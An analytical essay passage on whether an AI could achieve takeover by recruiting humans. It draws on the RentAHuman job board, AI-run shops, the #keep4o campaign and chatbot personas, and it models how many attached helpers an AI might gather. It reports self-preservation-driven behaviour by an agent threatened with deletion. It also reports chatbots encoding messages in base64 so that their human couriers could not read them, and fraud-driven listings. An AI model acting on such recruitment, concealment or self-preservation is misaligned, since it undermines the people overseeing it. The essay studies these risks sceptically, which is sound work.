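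The lie made the case famous, but nobody knows whether the model needed it, because no second worker got an honest answer. The worker may just have been curious. By then, people had been solving CAPTCHAs for software for more than a decade, for as little as a dollar per thousand, according to earlier research cited in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). Solving a CAPTCHA is also about the easiest task to hire a stranger for, because the instructions fit on one line, the answer comes back as text, and the website rejects a wrong answer at once. So the case is decent evidence that a model can word a request and keep a nervous helper cooperating, but poor evidence that a model could have thought of hiring someone, found the worker and paid them.

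### A job board for AI agents

By 2026 software could do those missing steps itself. In early February, Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. An AI agent is a model that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. People create profiles with their skills and location. An agent connects to the site through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside tools.

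The agent can then search for a worker and book one, or post a "bounty" that describes the task and states the pay per worker and the number of places. The agent or its owner chooses among the people who apply. The worker does the job and sends proof, and a third party holds the pay in escrow until whoever posted the job approves the proof. At launch the site paid in stablecoins, digital money whose value follows an ordinary currency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Early listings offered $100 for holding up a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign" and $5 for photographs of things an AI would find fascinating or confusing. According to Semafor, which cites a report in WIRED, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

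Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, made the first measurements. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 public listings, posted over two weeks. One listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and together they offered 12,049 places for workers. (The home page advertised "12,049 total bounties", so the more than 11,000 job ads in WIRED's report were probably places too.) Each poster's identifier shows how the listing arrived, so the researchers could compare channels.

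| How the listing reached the site | Listings | Applications | Share of places filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web browser | 204 | 21,393 | 1.1% |
| API | 52 | 4,906 | 0.4% |
| MCP | 47 | 3,654 | 0.3% |

The applications in this breakdown add up to 29,953, but Mehta and Deshkumar also give a total of 50,953 without explaining the difference. Even the lower total averages about 100 applications per listing, but the median was 29 because a few listings attracted thousands. Median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, and more than a third of the listings paid under $10.

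Finding applicants was easy. The 99 listings posted through the API or MCP drew about 86 applications each, and the browser listings drew about 105. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that used a program, so applicants could not tell whether they would be working for an AI. The application counts therefore don't show that people are happy to work for one.

An AI did not necessarily write those 99 listings. Mehta and Deshkumar caution that a person can use an API key directly or supervise an agent connected through MCP. They offer three signs that much of the posting was automatic. Some accounts posted in bursts, including one that posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Some reused the same wording, and some told workers to send their results to an address on the poster's own machine, which makes sense only if a program is running there to receive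 them. It is therefore unlikely that somebody typed each listing by hand, but a simple script with no AI in it would leave the same traces, and Wilkins, in *Jobless Men Keep Going*, described the board meant for AI agents as infested with humans. The count could also miss some AI listings, because an agent that drives a web browser looks like a person. The true number of listings from AI agents could be well below 99 or somewhat above it.

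A few listings do look like an agent's work. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor. Another listing, which got 31 applications, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with exact positions for the screws and the camera and the explanation "I need a body". A human could just as easily have written it as a joke.

### What the workers delivered and got paid

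All this measures willingness to apply, and the site's records contain very little about finished work. Posters had marked 37 of the 303 listings as completed, but 35 of those 37 show no worker hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect a practice they call engage-then-ghost, in which a poster gets people to do the task as part of their application and then closes the listing without accepting or paying anyone. One of the researchers tested this once by applying for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted his application or paid him.

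One trial can't show how common the practice is. Some posters may have tried the site, lost interest and closed their listings. Others may have paid outside it, since 18 listings steered applicants towards contact or payment elsewhere. None of these explanations makes the site look like a working labor market. A reporter who looked for jobs there for two days earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

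One completed job ended in a dispute over payment. In March 2026 the content creator Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez returned a lobster to the sea for an AI agent called Klawfman and filmed the lobster's first steps on the ocean floor. Futurism's *Liberation Day* (2026) reports that the bot announced the release of $270 from escrow, while Alvarez complained that he had worked for two days and been ignored and not paid. The people who ran the bot said they had sent the money and blamed the website. They had also helped with the job, so it was not fully automated.

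RentAHuman had 10,000 users within two days of its launch, by its founder's count, and 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. In December 2026 the company claimed more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. Profiles are free to create, so this figure counts people who were curious enough to sign up.

Most of what these people could sell was also not physical. More than nine in ten listings were for jobs that could be done from anywhere, and Mehta and Deshkumar count only 14 that required someone to be in a particular place. So despite the company's pitch that it can give an AI a body, the early demand was mostly for accounts, clicks and phone calls, which software struggles with because websites and institutions require a human.

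Some of the demand was plainly dishonest. The researchers sorted the suspicious listings into six categories: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, getting around login checks, and referral bonus abuse. People applied for these too, in some cases by the dozen. The categories are broad. Reconnaissance, the largest, includes phoning a public library to ask for its opening hours and delivering a cold soft drink to someone in Barcelona. Seven simple rules based on wording and price would have flagged 52 listings with one false alarm. The researchers wrote the rules after studying those same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, but the site seemed to have no screening.

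### An employer with no eyes and no court

Anyone who hires help faces what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to do what you want when you cannot fully see what they do. The principal hires and the agent does the work, so an AI agent that hires people is the principal. A human employer can check on the work in person, sign a contract and, if things go badly, sue or call the police. An AI acting by itself sees only what people send it. It cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name, so it cannot sue, and it would be asked to identify itself if it called the police.

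The first difficulty for an AI that hires people is writing instructions that a stranger cannot misread. The listing for the library call was a good example, since it required the number dialled, the time of the call and the exact hours. But this works only for jobs with an obvious end point. No written description covers everything involved in keeping a shop tidy or winning over a landlord, and a human boss fills the gaps by correcting people as they go. None of the site's tools helps with this, and there are more gaps to fill when one worker's result feeds into another's.

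The employer must then find out whether the worker did the job. Some work is easy to check, since a CAPTCHA answer is either right or wrong and a program either runs or crashes. For other work, the usual proof is a photograph, sometimes with the time and location attached. A photograph is good evidence that a sign stood on a corner at noon, but weak evidence that it was still there at one, and it is no use for judging whether a locksmith fitted a lock properly. Workers can also fake pictures, and image generators have made that easy. The employer could send another stranger to inspect the work, but would then have to pay a second person, who would also know about the job.

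With escrow, the worker knows the money exists and the employer doesn't have to pay in advance. But on RentAHuman, whoever posted the job decides whether the work was good enough, so escrow protects the employer much better than the worker. It does nothing for applicants who do the task before they are accepted, and it cannot settle a dispute like the one over the lobster. An AI that exploited this would save money for a while, until workers learned to ask for payment first or stayed away.

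What remains is the worker who cheats on purpose. A court would punish him, and without one the employer can only refuse to pay and leave a bad rating. A small calculation gives an idea of how far that goes. Say a job pays $w$, doing it properly costs the worker $c$ in time and trouble, a check catches bad work with probability $p$, and a clean record is worth $R$ to the worker in future jobs. If a worker who gets caught loses both the pay and the record, honest work brings $w + R - c$ and cheating brings $(1-p)(w+R)$ on average. Honesty pays when

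$$p\,(w + R) \ge c.$$

If a job pays $25, takes $15 worth of effort and offers no prospect of more work, the employer has to catch at least 60 percent of bad work to make good work worthwhile for the worker. If a good record is worth another $50 in future earnings, catching one case in five is enough. An employer that pays well and always has more work to offer can therefore manage with quite poor checks. RentAHuman was far from meeting these conditions in February 2026, because it filled only about one place in a hundred and so gave workers hardly any future earnings to protect.

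Things get worse for the employer when the worker is holding something valuable. Someone who walks off with goods worth $V$ gives up the pay and the record but also saves the effort, so honest delivery pays only if

$$V \le w + R - c.$$

With the same figures, the limit is $60. Better photographs don't help, because the employer knows exactly what happened and can do nothing about it. By this estimate, ratings and escrow are enough to hire someone to collect a parcel but not to hold a warehouse lease, the kind of thing Karnofsky's human allies would have to hold for an AI. The AI could raise the limit by offering a long stream of well-paid work, as a big customer does with a small supplier. It could also hire through a company or person with a legal identity, who can sue, but it would then have to trust that intermediary with far more than $60.

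The calculation underestimates how reliable people are. Many would deliver the parcel anyway, out of habit or pride or because they said they would, and an employer that needs only errands done can tolerate some failed errands.

### AI systems as bosses

The longest test of an AI in charge of employees is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that gives AI systems real businesses to run, put it under an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. It advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It turned down computer science and physics students because they had never worked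 in a shop. When one applicant remarked on the missing picture, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. In a post on the shop's website, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists staff schedules among the dozens of decisions it makes a day and says it asks "the Board" when it gets stuck.

Luna hired people smoothly but had trouble managing them. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and the lateness went on for months until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for existing policies and then asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models and says in its announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026),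 that most models would have done the same. But recommending a dismissal is easy once somebody has asked the question. In July, while running on a newer model, Luna logged "no issue" when an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late.

Luna had the arrival times and a written rule to apply, but did not act on what it knew. Poor vision cannot explain this, and neither can the lack of access to a court, since Luna had a legal employer behind it. Fortune notes that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a worker said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Its bank balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months.

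The guaranteed pay also makes the shop a poor model of a hidden AI employer. The applicants took a normal job with a registered company, except that their manager was an AI. The shop does show that job seekers will accept an AI manager, at least when a company guarantees their wages.

Euronews (2026) reported that Mona, the AI agent managing Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and hired them. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café's kitchen, which had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. They later set up a shelf of its odder purchases where customers could see it, according to the lab's own post, quoted by Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Helpful employees can make up for some of a manager's ignorance, which helps an AI that works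 through people. But these baristas knew what the business was for, and workers who know less about their task, such as a courier who doesn't know what a box should contain, can't warn of such mistakes.

An AI can also organize people without paying them. AI Digest's AI Village project gives several AI agents a computer each and a shared chat. In May 2025, four of them set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The event took place in a San Francisco park on 18 June. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* puts attendance at 23, while its project timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), gives about 25. The agents needed a host. One emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both agreed. Another asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo, who worked with a group that studies whether AI systems could have welfare, volunteered first.

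In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes the job from the worker's side. Fifteen minutes after she wrote in, an agent sent her the place, the time and a clear list of duties. Her next three emails went unanswered because the agents were offline. The slides with the story arrived 52 minutes before the start. One of the audience's possible choices led to a passage that made no sense, so she asked the agents to fix it while everyone waited. She had brought her own satellite internet connection because the park has bad reception. She says she did the job mostly out of curiosity, was free that evening, and takes her word seriously once she has given it. The agents had no leverage over her, and with a less conscientious volunteer the event could easily have collapsed.

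The people running the project also did a good deal. Around day 20 they asked the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and they found the person who filmed the event. One agent had invented a budget and sent only one email to a venue in 26 days. The agents also spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up, even though several humans told them it had never existed. Most of the audience were people Schiavo knew, so the headcount overstates how much the agents did to fill the park.

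Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) summarizes a video from the autumn of 2026 in which the mathematician Hannah Fry describes an AI agent called Cass. She and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave Cass an email account, social media and a payment card for about two weeks, with very little supervision. When asked to buy 50 paperclips, Cass found a bargain but could not get past the checks that websites use against bots, the same obstacle that the TaskRabbit worker removed in 2023, and it ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs. Cass did set up an online mug shop without being shown how. When the team threatened to delete it unless it made a sale by nine in the morning, it wrote to a newspaper's technology editor and to the Science Museum in London, but it sold nothing.

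Cass did worse when Fry joined the group chat as a software engineer called George. The team had already warned Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass gave him its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. Escrow and ratings do not protect against this, because a dishonest worker who can manipulate an employer this way can talk it into approving the payment without faking a photograph.

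## People who act for a chatbot without pay

A paid stranger has little reason to be loyal to an AI employer that can neither watch him nor sue him. Someone who cares about a chatbot may need no wages and little checking, so attachment could give an AI lasting helpers, who are hard to get with money. Since 2025, thousands of people have worked without pay for causes that chatbots inspired. Some campaigned to stop a company from withdrawing a model, and others spread texts that their chatbots had written. These efforts are the best evidence so far on whether attachment gets people to act for months at a time outside an experiment.

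### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. It was warm, sometimes to the point of flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made it too agreeable. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested within hours, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints and brought the model back as an option for paying subscribers only, as The Decoder recalled in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

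*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Some people had named their chatbot and felt that a new model with the same name would be somebody else. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others said it had comforted them through depression. Lai cautions that people may heighten their feelings when they write for an audience, but there is no reason to doubt that many of them were grieving.

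Grief explains only part of the protest. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as other posts to talk about rights and consent (27.7 against 14.9 percent). Lai found no reliable link of this kind for the language of friendship and loss. These are only associations between words in posts, but they suggest that OpenAI did much of the mobilizing itself by taking away a choice that customers had paid for. An AI that wanted supporters could not count on its owner to provoke people in this way.

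The second round was larger, but it failed. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates its popularity among people who could choose it, since free users could not. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement. OpenAI retired the model as planned, although business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside their customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to the help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

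So the users won about six more months with the model, and OpenAI says their feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But they did not fully control which model they talked to during those months. In late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, whatever the user had selected.

They also never got their own copy of the model. Wu counts 976 posts that asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example by publishing the model's weights, the files needed to run it on other computers. An AI that wanted to survive would care much more about that than about a six-month extension, because the company couldn't shut down a copy it didn't control. OpenAI still offers versions of GPT-4o to software developers, but four days after the retirement it removed the one that had tracked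 the ChatGPT version.

No evidence shows that GPT-4o planned any of this. Adele Lopez, whose study of chatbot personas comes next, first thought the model had been lucky and later was "not so sure it was luck", but she offers no evidence of planning. Accident is enough to explain the campaign. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, users like a warm and agreeable manner, and some of them object when the company takes it away. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a similar warning, that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

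A later model could still learn from the episode, because the public text that developers train on now includes the protests, the reversal and what happened in February.

### Users who spread their chatbots' texts

People in the #keep4o campaign spoke for themselves, but *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who posted on behalf of a chatbot character, or persona, that they believed had awakened during their conversations. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most cases began with GPT-4o. OpenAI's late-April update, which it later reversed, came too late to explain the rise, so Lopez suspects the 27 March update.

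The cases tend to follow similar stages. A user introduces their chatbot's persona on a forum, usually with a long statement written by the chatbot about its own consciousness. They gradually stop posting about their earlier interests, and the chatbot writes more and more of their posts. The pair then start a project. Many projects spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. Others involve "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail for it to continue in a new chat or on another company's model. People also set up forums and websites, campaign for AI rights, and publish manifestos full of spirals and mysticism, often with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of future models.

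Some users also carried messages between two chatbots by copying and pasting. In one such exchange the chatbots switched to base64, a way of encoding text that a person can't read at a glance. Lopez presumes that the people passing the messages along no longer knew what they said, which would make them unwitting helpers. Lopez decoded the messages and found that they included commitments to non-violence.

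This is months of unpaid work, and it goes well beyond signing a petition. Lopez's post is weak evidence of how often this happens, or why. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern and does not count them or compare them with accounts that did not fit. Most of the private conversations are missing, so it is usually unclear whether the person or the chatbot first suggested a project. In many cases the link to GPT-4o is circumstantial. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as predictors, but without a comparison group, they might just be common among people who write about such things on Reddit. Some users may also have been playing a role.

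Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic because they feed a user's false beliefs and get the user to spread them, though not necessarily on purpose. Lopez sees others as more like an odd kind of friendship, and says the effects on users range from preventing suicide to causing it. The first commenter on the post objects that the users may be altruists. Anyone who believed that a sentient being was in distress might post strange texts to help it, and we don't call charity volunteers infected for helping. Lopez replies that many users also enjoyed a sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, notes that the parasite comparison had mostly been used to describe the cases and asks what it predicts.

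For recruitment, it matters which of them is right, because the two kinds of helper would stop for different reasons. An altruist stops after learning that the belief is false, and Lopez reports that people most often broke away after a lie that was too blatant. Someone who enjoys feeling chosen may be harder to disillusion but also harder to direct, because most of the jobs in a plan are dull and anonymous and would not make anyone feel special.

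Almost everything the helpers produced was text on the internet. Some pairs wrote plans for replacing present-day civilization, which Lopez found "very silly" and written with little attempt at realism. The helpers were willing, but the chatbot's ideas about what to do with them were poor, and their willingness did not improve those ideas.

### How many people are strongly attached

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of active users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, this meant about 1.2 million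 people with a strong attachment and 560,000 with possible psychosis or mania.

OpenAI warns that the figures could change materially, because such conversations are rare and small differences in measurement have a large effect. Its detection system wrongly flags some people in order to miss fewer, and the groups overlap, so their figures can't simply be added. Outsiders can't check the figures against the conversations. Above all, these people may need help. Nothing in the estimates suggests that most of them would do anything for ChatGPT beyond talking to it.

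Research on the causes is still at an early stage. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The New York Times, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reports that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and that their conversations had more emotional content. But loneliness could lead people to use a chatbot more, and using it more could also make them lonelier.

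*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is based on the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Unlike surveys, the logs show how such conversations develop. But the participants volunteered and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The overview in *DelusionEval* (2026) lists feedback loops and flattery among the suspected mechanisms. In such a loop, a person might propose an idea, get enthusiastic agreement and return with a bolder version.

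Delusion would be a poor basis for recruitment, because a person who is losing touch with reality is hard to direct and likely to worry family and doctors. Lopez also treats psychosis as the exception among the persona cases, so those cases only partly overlap with cases of delusion.

Developers can also reduce the number of users who become attached. In OpenAI's October tests, outside clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it has a strong reason to keep reducing such answers, since a court has combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It also has reasons to do the opposite, and it made its later models warmer because the #keep4o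 campaigners had asked for it.

### Why the average is the wrong measure

The persuasion experiments measured how far a conversation moves the average person, but a recruiter who needs only one helper can ignore the average. Suppose a chatbot's way of talking makes 99,999 people one point less willing to help it, on a 100-point scale, and one person 100 points more willing. The average effect is about minus one point, so researchers would conclude that this way of talking backfires. Yet a recruiter who used it on all 100,000 people would gain a devoted helper.

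An experiment would probably not include that person either. With 7,000 participants, roughly the number in the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chance of including even one such person is about 7 percent. Laboratory studies therefore provide very little evidence either way about the most susceptible people.

The number of these people depends on the size of the audience, $N$, and the share who are susceptible, $p$. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Take a somewhat larger service with 1.2 billion, and suppose that one person in 100,000 would act on its behalf:

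$$N \times p = 1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 12{,}000.$$

That is more people than work for most companies. The rate is a guess, but it can be roughly checked against the #keep4o campaign. Wu counted 6,270 accounts, or about 0.8 for every 100,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in the autumn of 2025. Counting one hashtag on one platform misses many supporters, and some people may have used several accounts, but the guess is at least plausible.

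The check also weakens the argument, because the rate of roughly one in 100,000 is for writing public posts for a chatbot, which is legal and takes a minute. Far fewer people would presumably steal for it or risk prison. If one in a hundred of these helpers would, their number falls from 12,000 to 120, but nobody has measured that fraction.

The AI would also have to find the susceptible people. Suppose it had a test that correctly classified 99 percent of both susceptible and other people. Among 1.2 billion users, the test would flag nearly all of the 12,000 who are susceptible, but it would also wrongly flag about 12 million others. If the AI approached everyone flagged, only about one in a thousand would be susceptible, and any of the others might report it. An ordinary chatbot could not run the test, because it sees only one user's conversations.

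The persona cases suggest that an AI could find people to act for it more easily by letting them come forward. The #keep4o users also identified themselves publicly under a shared hashtag. This would save the AI from searching for them, but the company and the police could identify the same people.

### Whether they are the right people

Twelve thousand people spread evenly over 190 countries would be about 63 per country. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has a job that would matter directly to a takeover, such as guarding a data centre or running a power grid's control room. A takeover would need several such people in the same place at the same time, but 12,000 people chosen at random would include only one or two, probably nowhere near any others.

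People strongly attached to a chatbot probably hold the jobs a takeover would need less often than average. Many people turn to a chatbot for company because they are ill, isolated or out of work. Those whose attachment displaces relationships and obligations, which OpenAI counts as worrying, also tend to lose the colleagues, the trust and eventually the job that would make them useful to a plan. People discussing these cases online often say that the most devoted users seldom have the necessary skills or positions. This fits what users write about themselves, but it is an impression, and Wu deliberately drew no conclusions about who the users were. It is also no judgement on their abilities, since hardly anybody in the general population runs a power grid.

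Their loyalty is also narrow. The user who wrote about Rui was loyal to one character on one model, and a different AI could not have inherited that loyalty. OpenAI could weaken the bond overnight by changing the model, which makes such a user a weak ally against the company. Lopez noticed the persona posts declining from August 2025, and thinks the withdrawal of GPT-4o was the likely cause.

There is a good case that unpaid supporters could still be useful to an AI. Lopez found people "from all walks of life", including successful software developers, and programming is a common enough skill that 12,000 people would probably include dozens who have it. Much of what an AI might want from its supporters, such as renting a server, paying the bill every month and keeping quiet about it, takes no rare skill. A devoted person of ordinary ability can do that for years, and would be a better choice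 than the paid strangers on RentAHuman, who could steal anything worth more than their next few jobs.

The campaign also showed that such people can work together without instructions from the AI. They organized petitions and community actions across languages for more than seven months. Their demands differed, and many posts asked OpenAI to account for its decisions or give users more control rather than bring GPT-4o back. But the coordination was simple, because all of this was public pressure on one company and it did not matter if half the campaigners missed a day. Moving equipment or taking over an office requires different people to do different things in the right order, and one absence can ruin it.

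Attachment passes part of the test because it gets people to act without pay, repeatedly and sometimes together, which a single persuasive conversation has not been shown to do. But the recorded acts are mostly speech, and the people are scattered. Those figures describe today's most attached users, however, and AI systems reach many others. Lai found dependence on the model for work in 13 percent of posts, which came from people with workflows, clients and income at stake. A person in a useful position is more likely to depend on an AI for work than to love it, and that dependence would be a practical reason to keep it running.

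## Whether recruited people can replace skill and coordination

Logistics takes more than willing people like the #keep4o campaigners. Someone has to decide which jobs need doing and in what order, find people who can do them, and notice when one goes wrong. The recruitment objection holds only if an AI with little of this competence can get the same results by recruiting enough people. This is plausible for only some kinds of work, and standard economics helps identify which.

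### Substitutes and complements

A farmer who is short of workers can use more machines, so workers and machines are substitutes. A haulier with one lorry gains almost nothing by hiring a tenth driver, because lorries and drivers are complements.

Economists often describe the range between these extremes with a single formula. Let $I$ be an AI's influence over people, $C$ its own competence at logistics, hardware and organization, and $Y$ what it gets done:

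$$Y = \left[0.5\,I^r + 0.5\,C^r\right]^{1/r}$$

The two weights of 0.5 treat the inputs as equally important. The number $r$ sets how easily one can replace the other. At $r = 1$ they are perfect substitutes, and the lower $r$ is, the harder they are to swap. (At exactly $r = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, but as $r$ approaches 0 the result approaches $\sqrt{I \cdot C}$.)

The table starts with an AI like the weak deceiver of the timing argument, which has 100 arbitrary units of influence and one of competence. The last two columns each double one input and leave the other unchanged.

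| $r$ | How well influence replaces competence | $I = 100$, $C = 1$ | $I = 200$, $C = 1$ | $I = 100$, $C = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Completely | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |
| Near 0 | Partly | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| −1 | Poorly | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| Towards −∞ | Not at all | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The same AI gets about 50 times as much done in the top row as in the bottom one. In the top row, it gains most by recruiting more people. At $r = -1$, doubling its influence adds only 0.01, and even unlimited influence would not bring the output above 2, whereas doubling its competence nearly doubles the output. So in the top row, $t_R$, the date when an AI and its recruits could manage a takeover, comes soon after the AI becomes influential, while in the bottom row it comes at $t_C$, when the AI could do everything alone.

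The value of $r$ for an AI that works through people is unknown and probably varies by task. It should be high for getting a parcel across town and low for running a port. The formula treats the AI's competence as fixed, although the AI might hire a manager who has the skills it lacks. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which willing people were plentiful and organizational skill was scarce. A high $r$ would mean that the people made up for the missing skill, and a low $r$ that they stood idle or worked on the wrong thing.

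### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose an AI wants to fit out a small warehouse and hires people for all of it. One person signs the lease, another gets the electricity connected, others deliver the shelving, fit the locks and arrange insurance. Say there are 50 steps, each worker gets the step right 95 percent of the time, and any failure that nobody repairs ruins the project. The chance that the whole project succeeds is

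$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077.$$

Workers who are reliable 19 times out of 20 produce a project that fails 12 times out of 13.

Now let the AI check each step. It notices a share $q$ of the failures and has the step done again, once, with the same 95 percent chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \cdot q \cdot 0.95.$$

With ordinary workers, the project succeeds 26 percent of the time if the AI catches half of the failures and 70 percent of the time if it catches nine in ten. Using workers who are 99 percent reliable, with no checking at all, helps less than catching nine in ten failures, since the project then succeeds 61 percent of the time.

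An AI with a lot of influence might try hiring more people instead of checking their work. If it gives every step to three workers and goes with the majority, the plan has a 70 percent chance of success, exactly the same as with checks that catch nine failures in ten. But it now needs 150 people, any of whom might tell someone about the plan. Majority voting also works only for steps that produce an answer, such as a measurement or a price, and not for physical tasks such as fitting a lock.

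Assigning extra workers to each step doesn't protect against bad instructions, because they would all make the same mistake. If the AI gets the instructions wrong in 2 percent of steps and nobody notices, a fifty-step project succeeds at most 36 percent of the time, however good the workers are. But a good planner can reduce the number of steps. An AI that rents a warehouse with the shelving and locks already in place might need only ten. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success and nobody checks the work, all ten succeed about 60 percent of the time.

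Real projects tolerate mistakes better than this, because people can often fix one later and workers sometimes spot errors unprompted. But the success of any long project depends far more on planning and checking than on the number of workers. Planning and checking are organizational skills, so they are part of $C$. Influence therefore substitutes well for competence in a short errand but poorly in a long project, even when the workers and their pay are the same.

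### How well AI systems plan and check

*Human Tool* (2026) gives a reason to expect AI systems to be good at managing people. It lists the parts of management as breaking work into tasks, assigning roles, monitoring and adapting, and argues that people often fail at them because their attention and consistency are limited. It proposes a framework for human-agent collaboration in which an AI runs the project and calls on people much as a program calls on a tool.

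*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI manager on 20 simulated projects, including an airline launch and a contract negotiation, staffed by AI workers and simulated humans. Each project started with a list of tasks and a map of their dependencies. The manager ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and could take up to 100 actions, such as assigning or splitting a task, inspecting the result or sending a message.

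When the AI managed projects step by step, it scored an average of 0.31 out of 1 for reaching their goals. Choosing the type of action at random scored 0.14. The best result, 0.50, came from assigning every task at the start and never intervening, so the AI's supervision seems to have done more harm than good. The AI often left people waiting, because one slow human task held up everything that depended on it, and a run took 47 hours on average. The hands-off approach was worse at keeping to the projects' rules (0.48 against 0.59), a weakness that matters more for an audit than for a marketing campaign.

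The study used simulated workers, who behave as their programmers decide, and GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. It also suggests that planning improves with newer models. GPT-5 split tasks up 14 times as often as the older GPT-4.1 and added 26 times as many links between tasks, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked for updates. Measurements in 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, show steep progress on long tasks but mostly cover software work, not managing people. Feedback can be slower in management, where a missed delivery may go unreported for days, than in programming, where a failed test can show up within seconds.

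Andon Labs put a shop and a café with real staff under AI managers. In both, capable people were available but there was little coordination. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), two doctors visited Andon Market in June and tried to buy mugs. Luna, the AI that runs the shop, was offline, and the human employee there could not take cash, a card or an app payment because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken. On the day after the shop opened, Luna had lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

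Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona, the café's AI manager, ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hiring another barista would not have fixed the ordering. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the model lost track of earlier orders because it can take into account only a limited amount of text at once.

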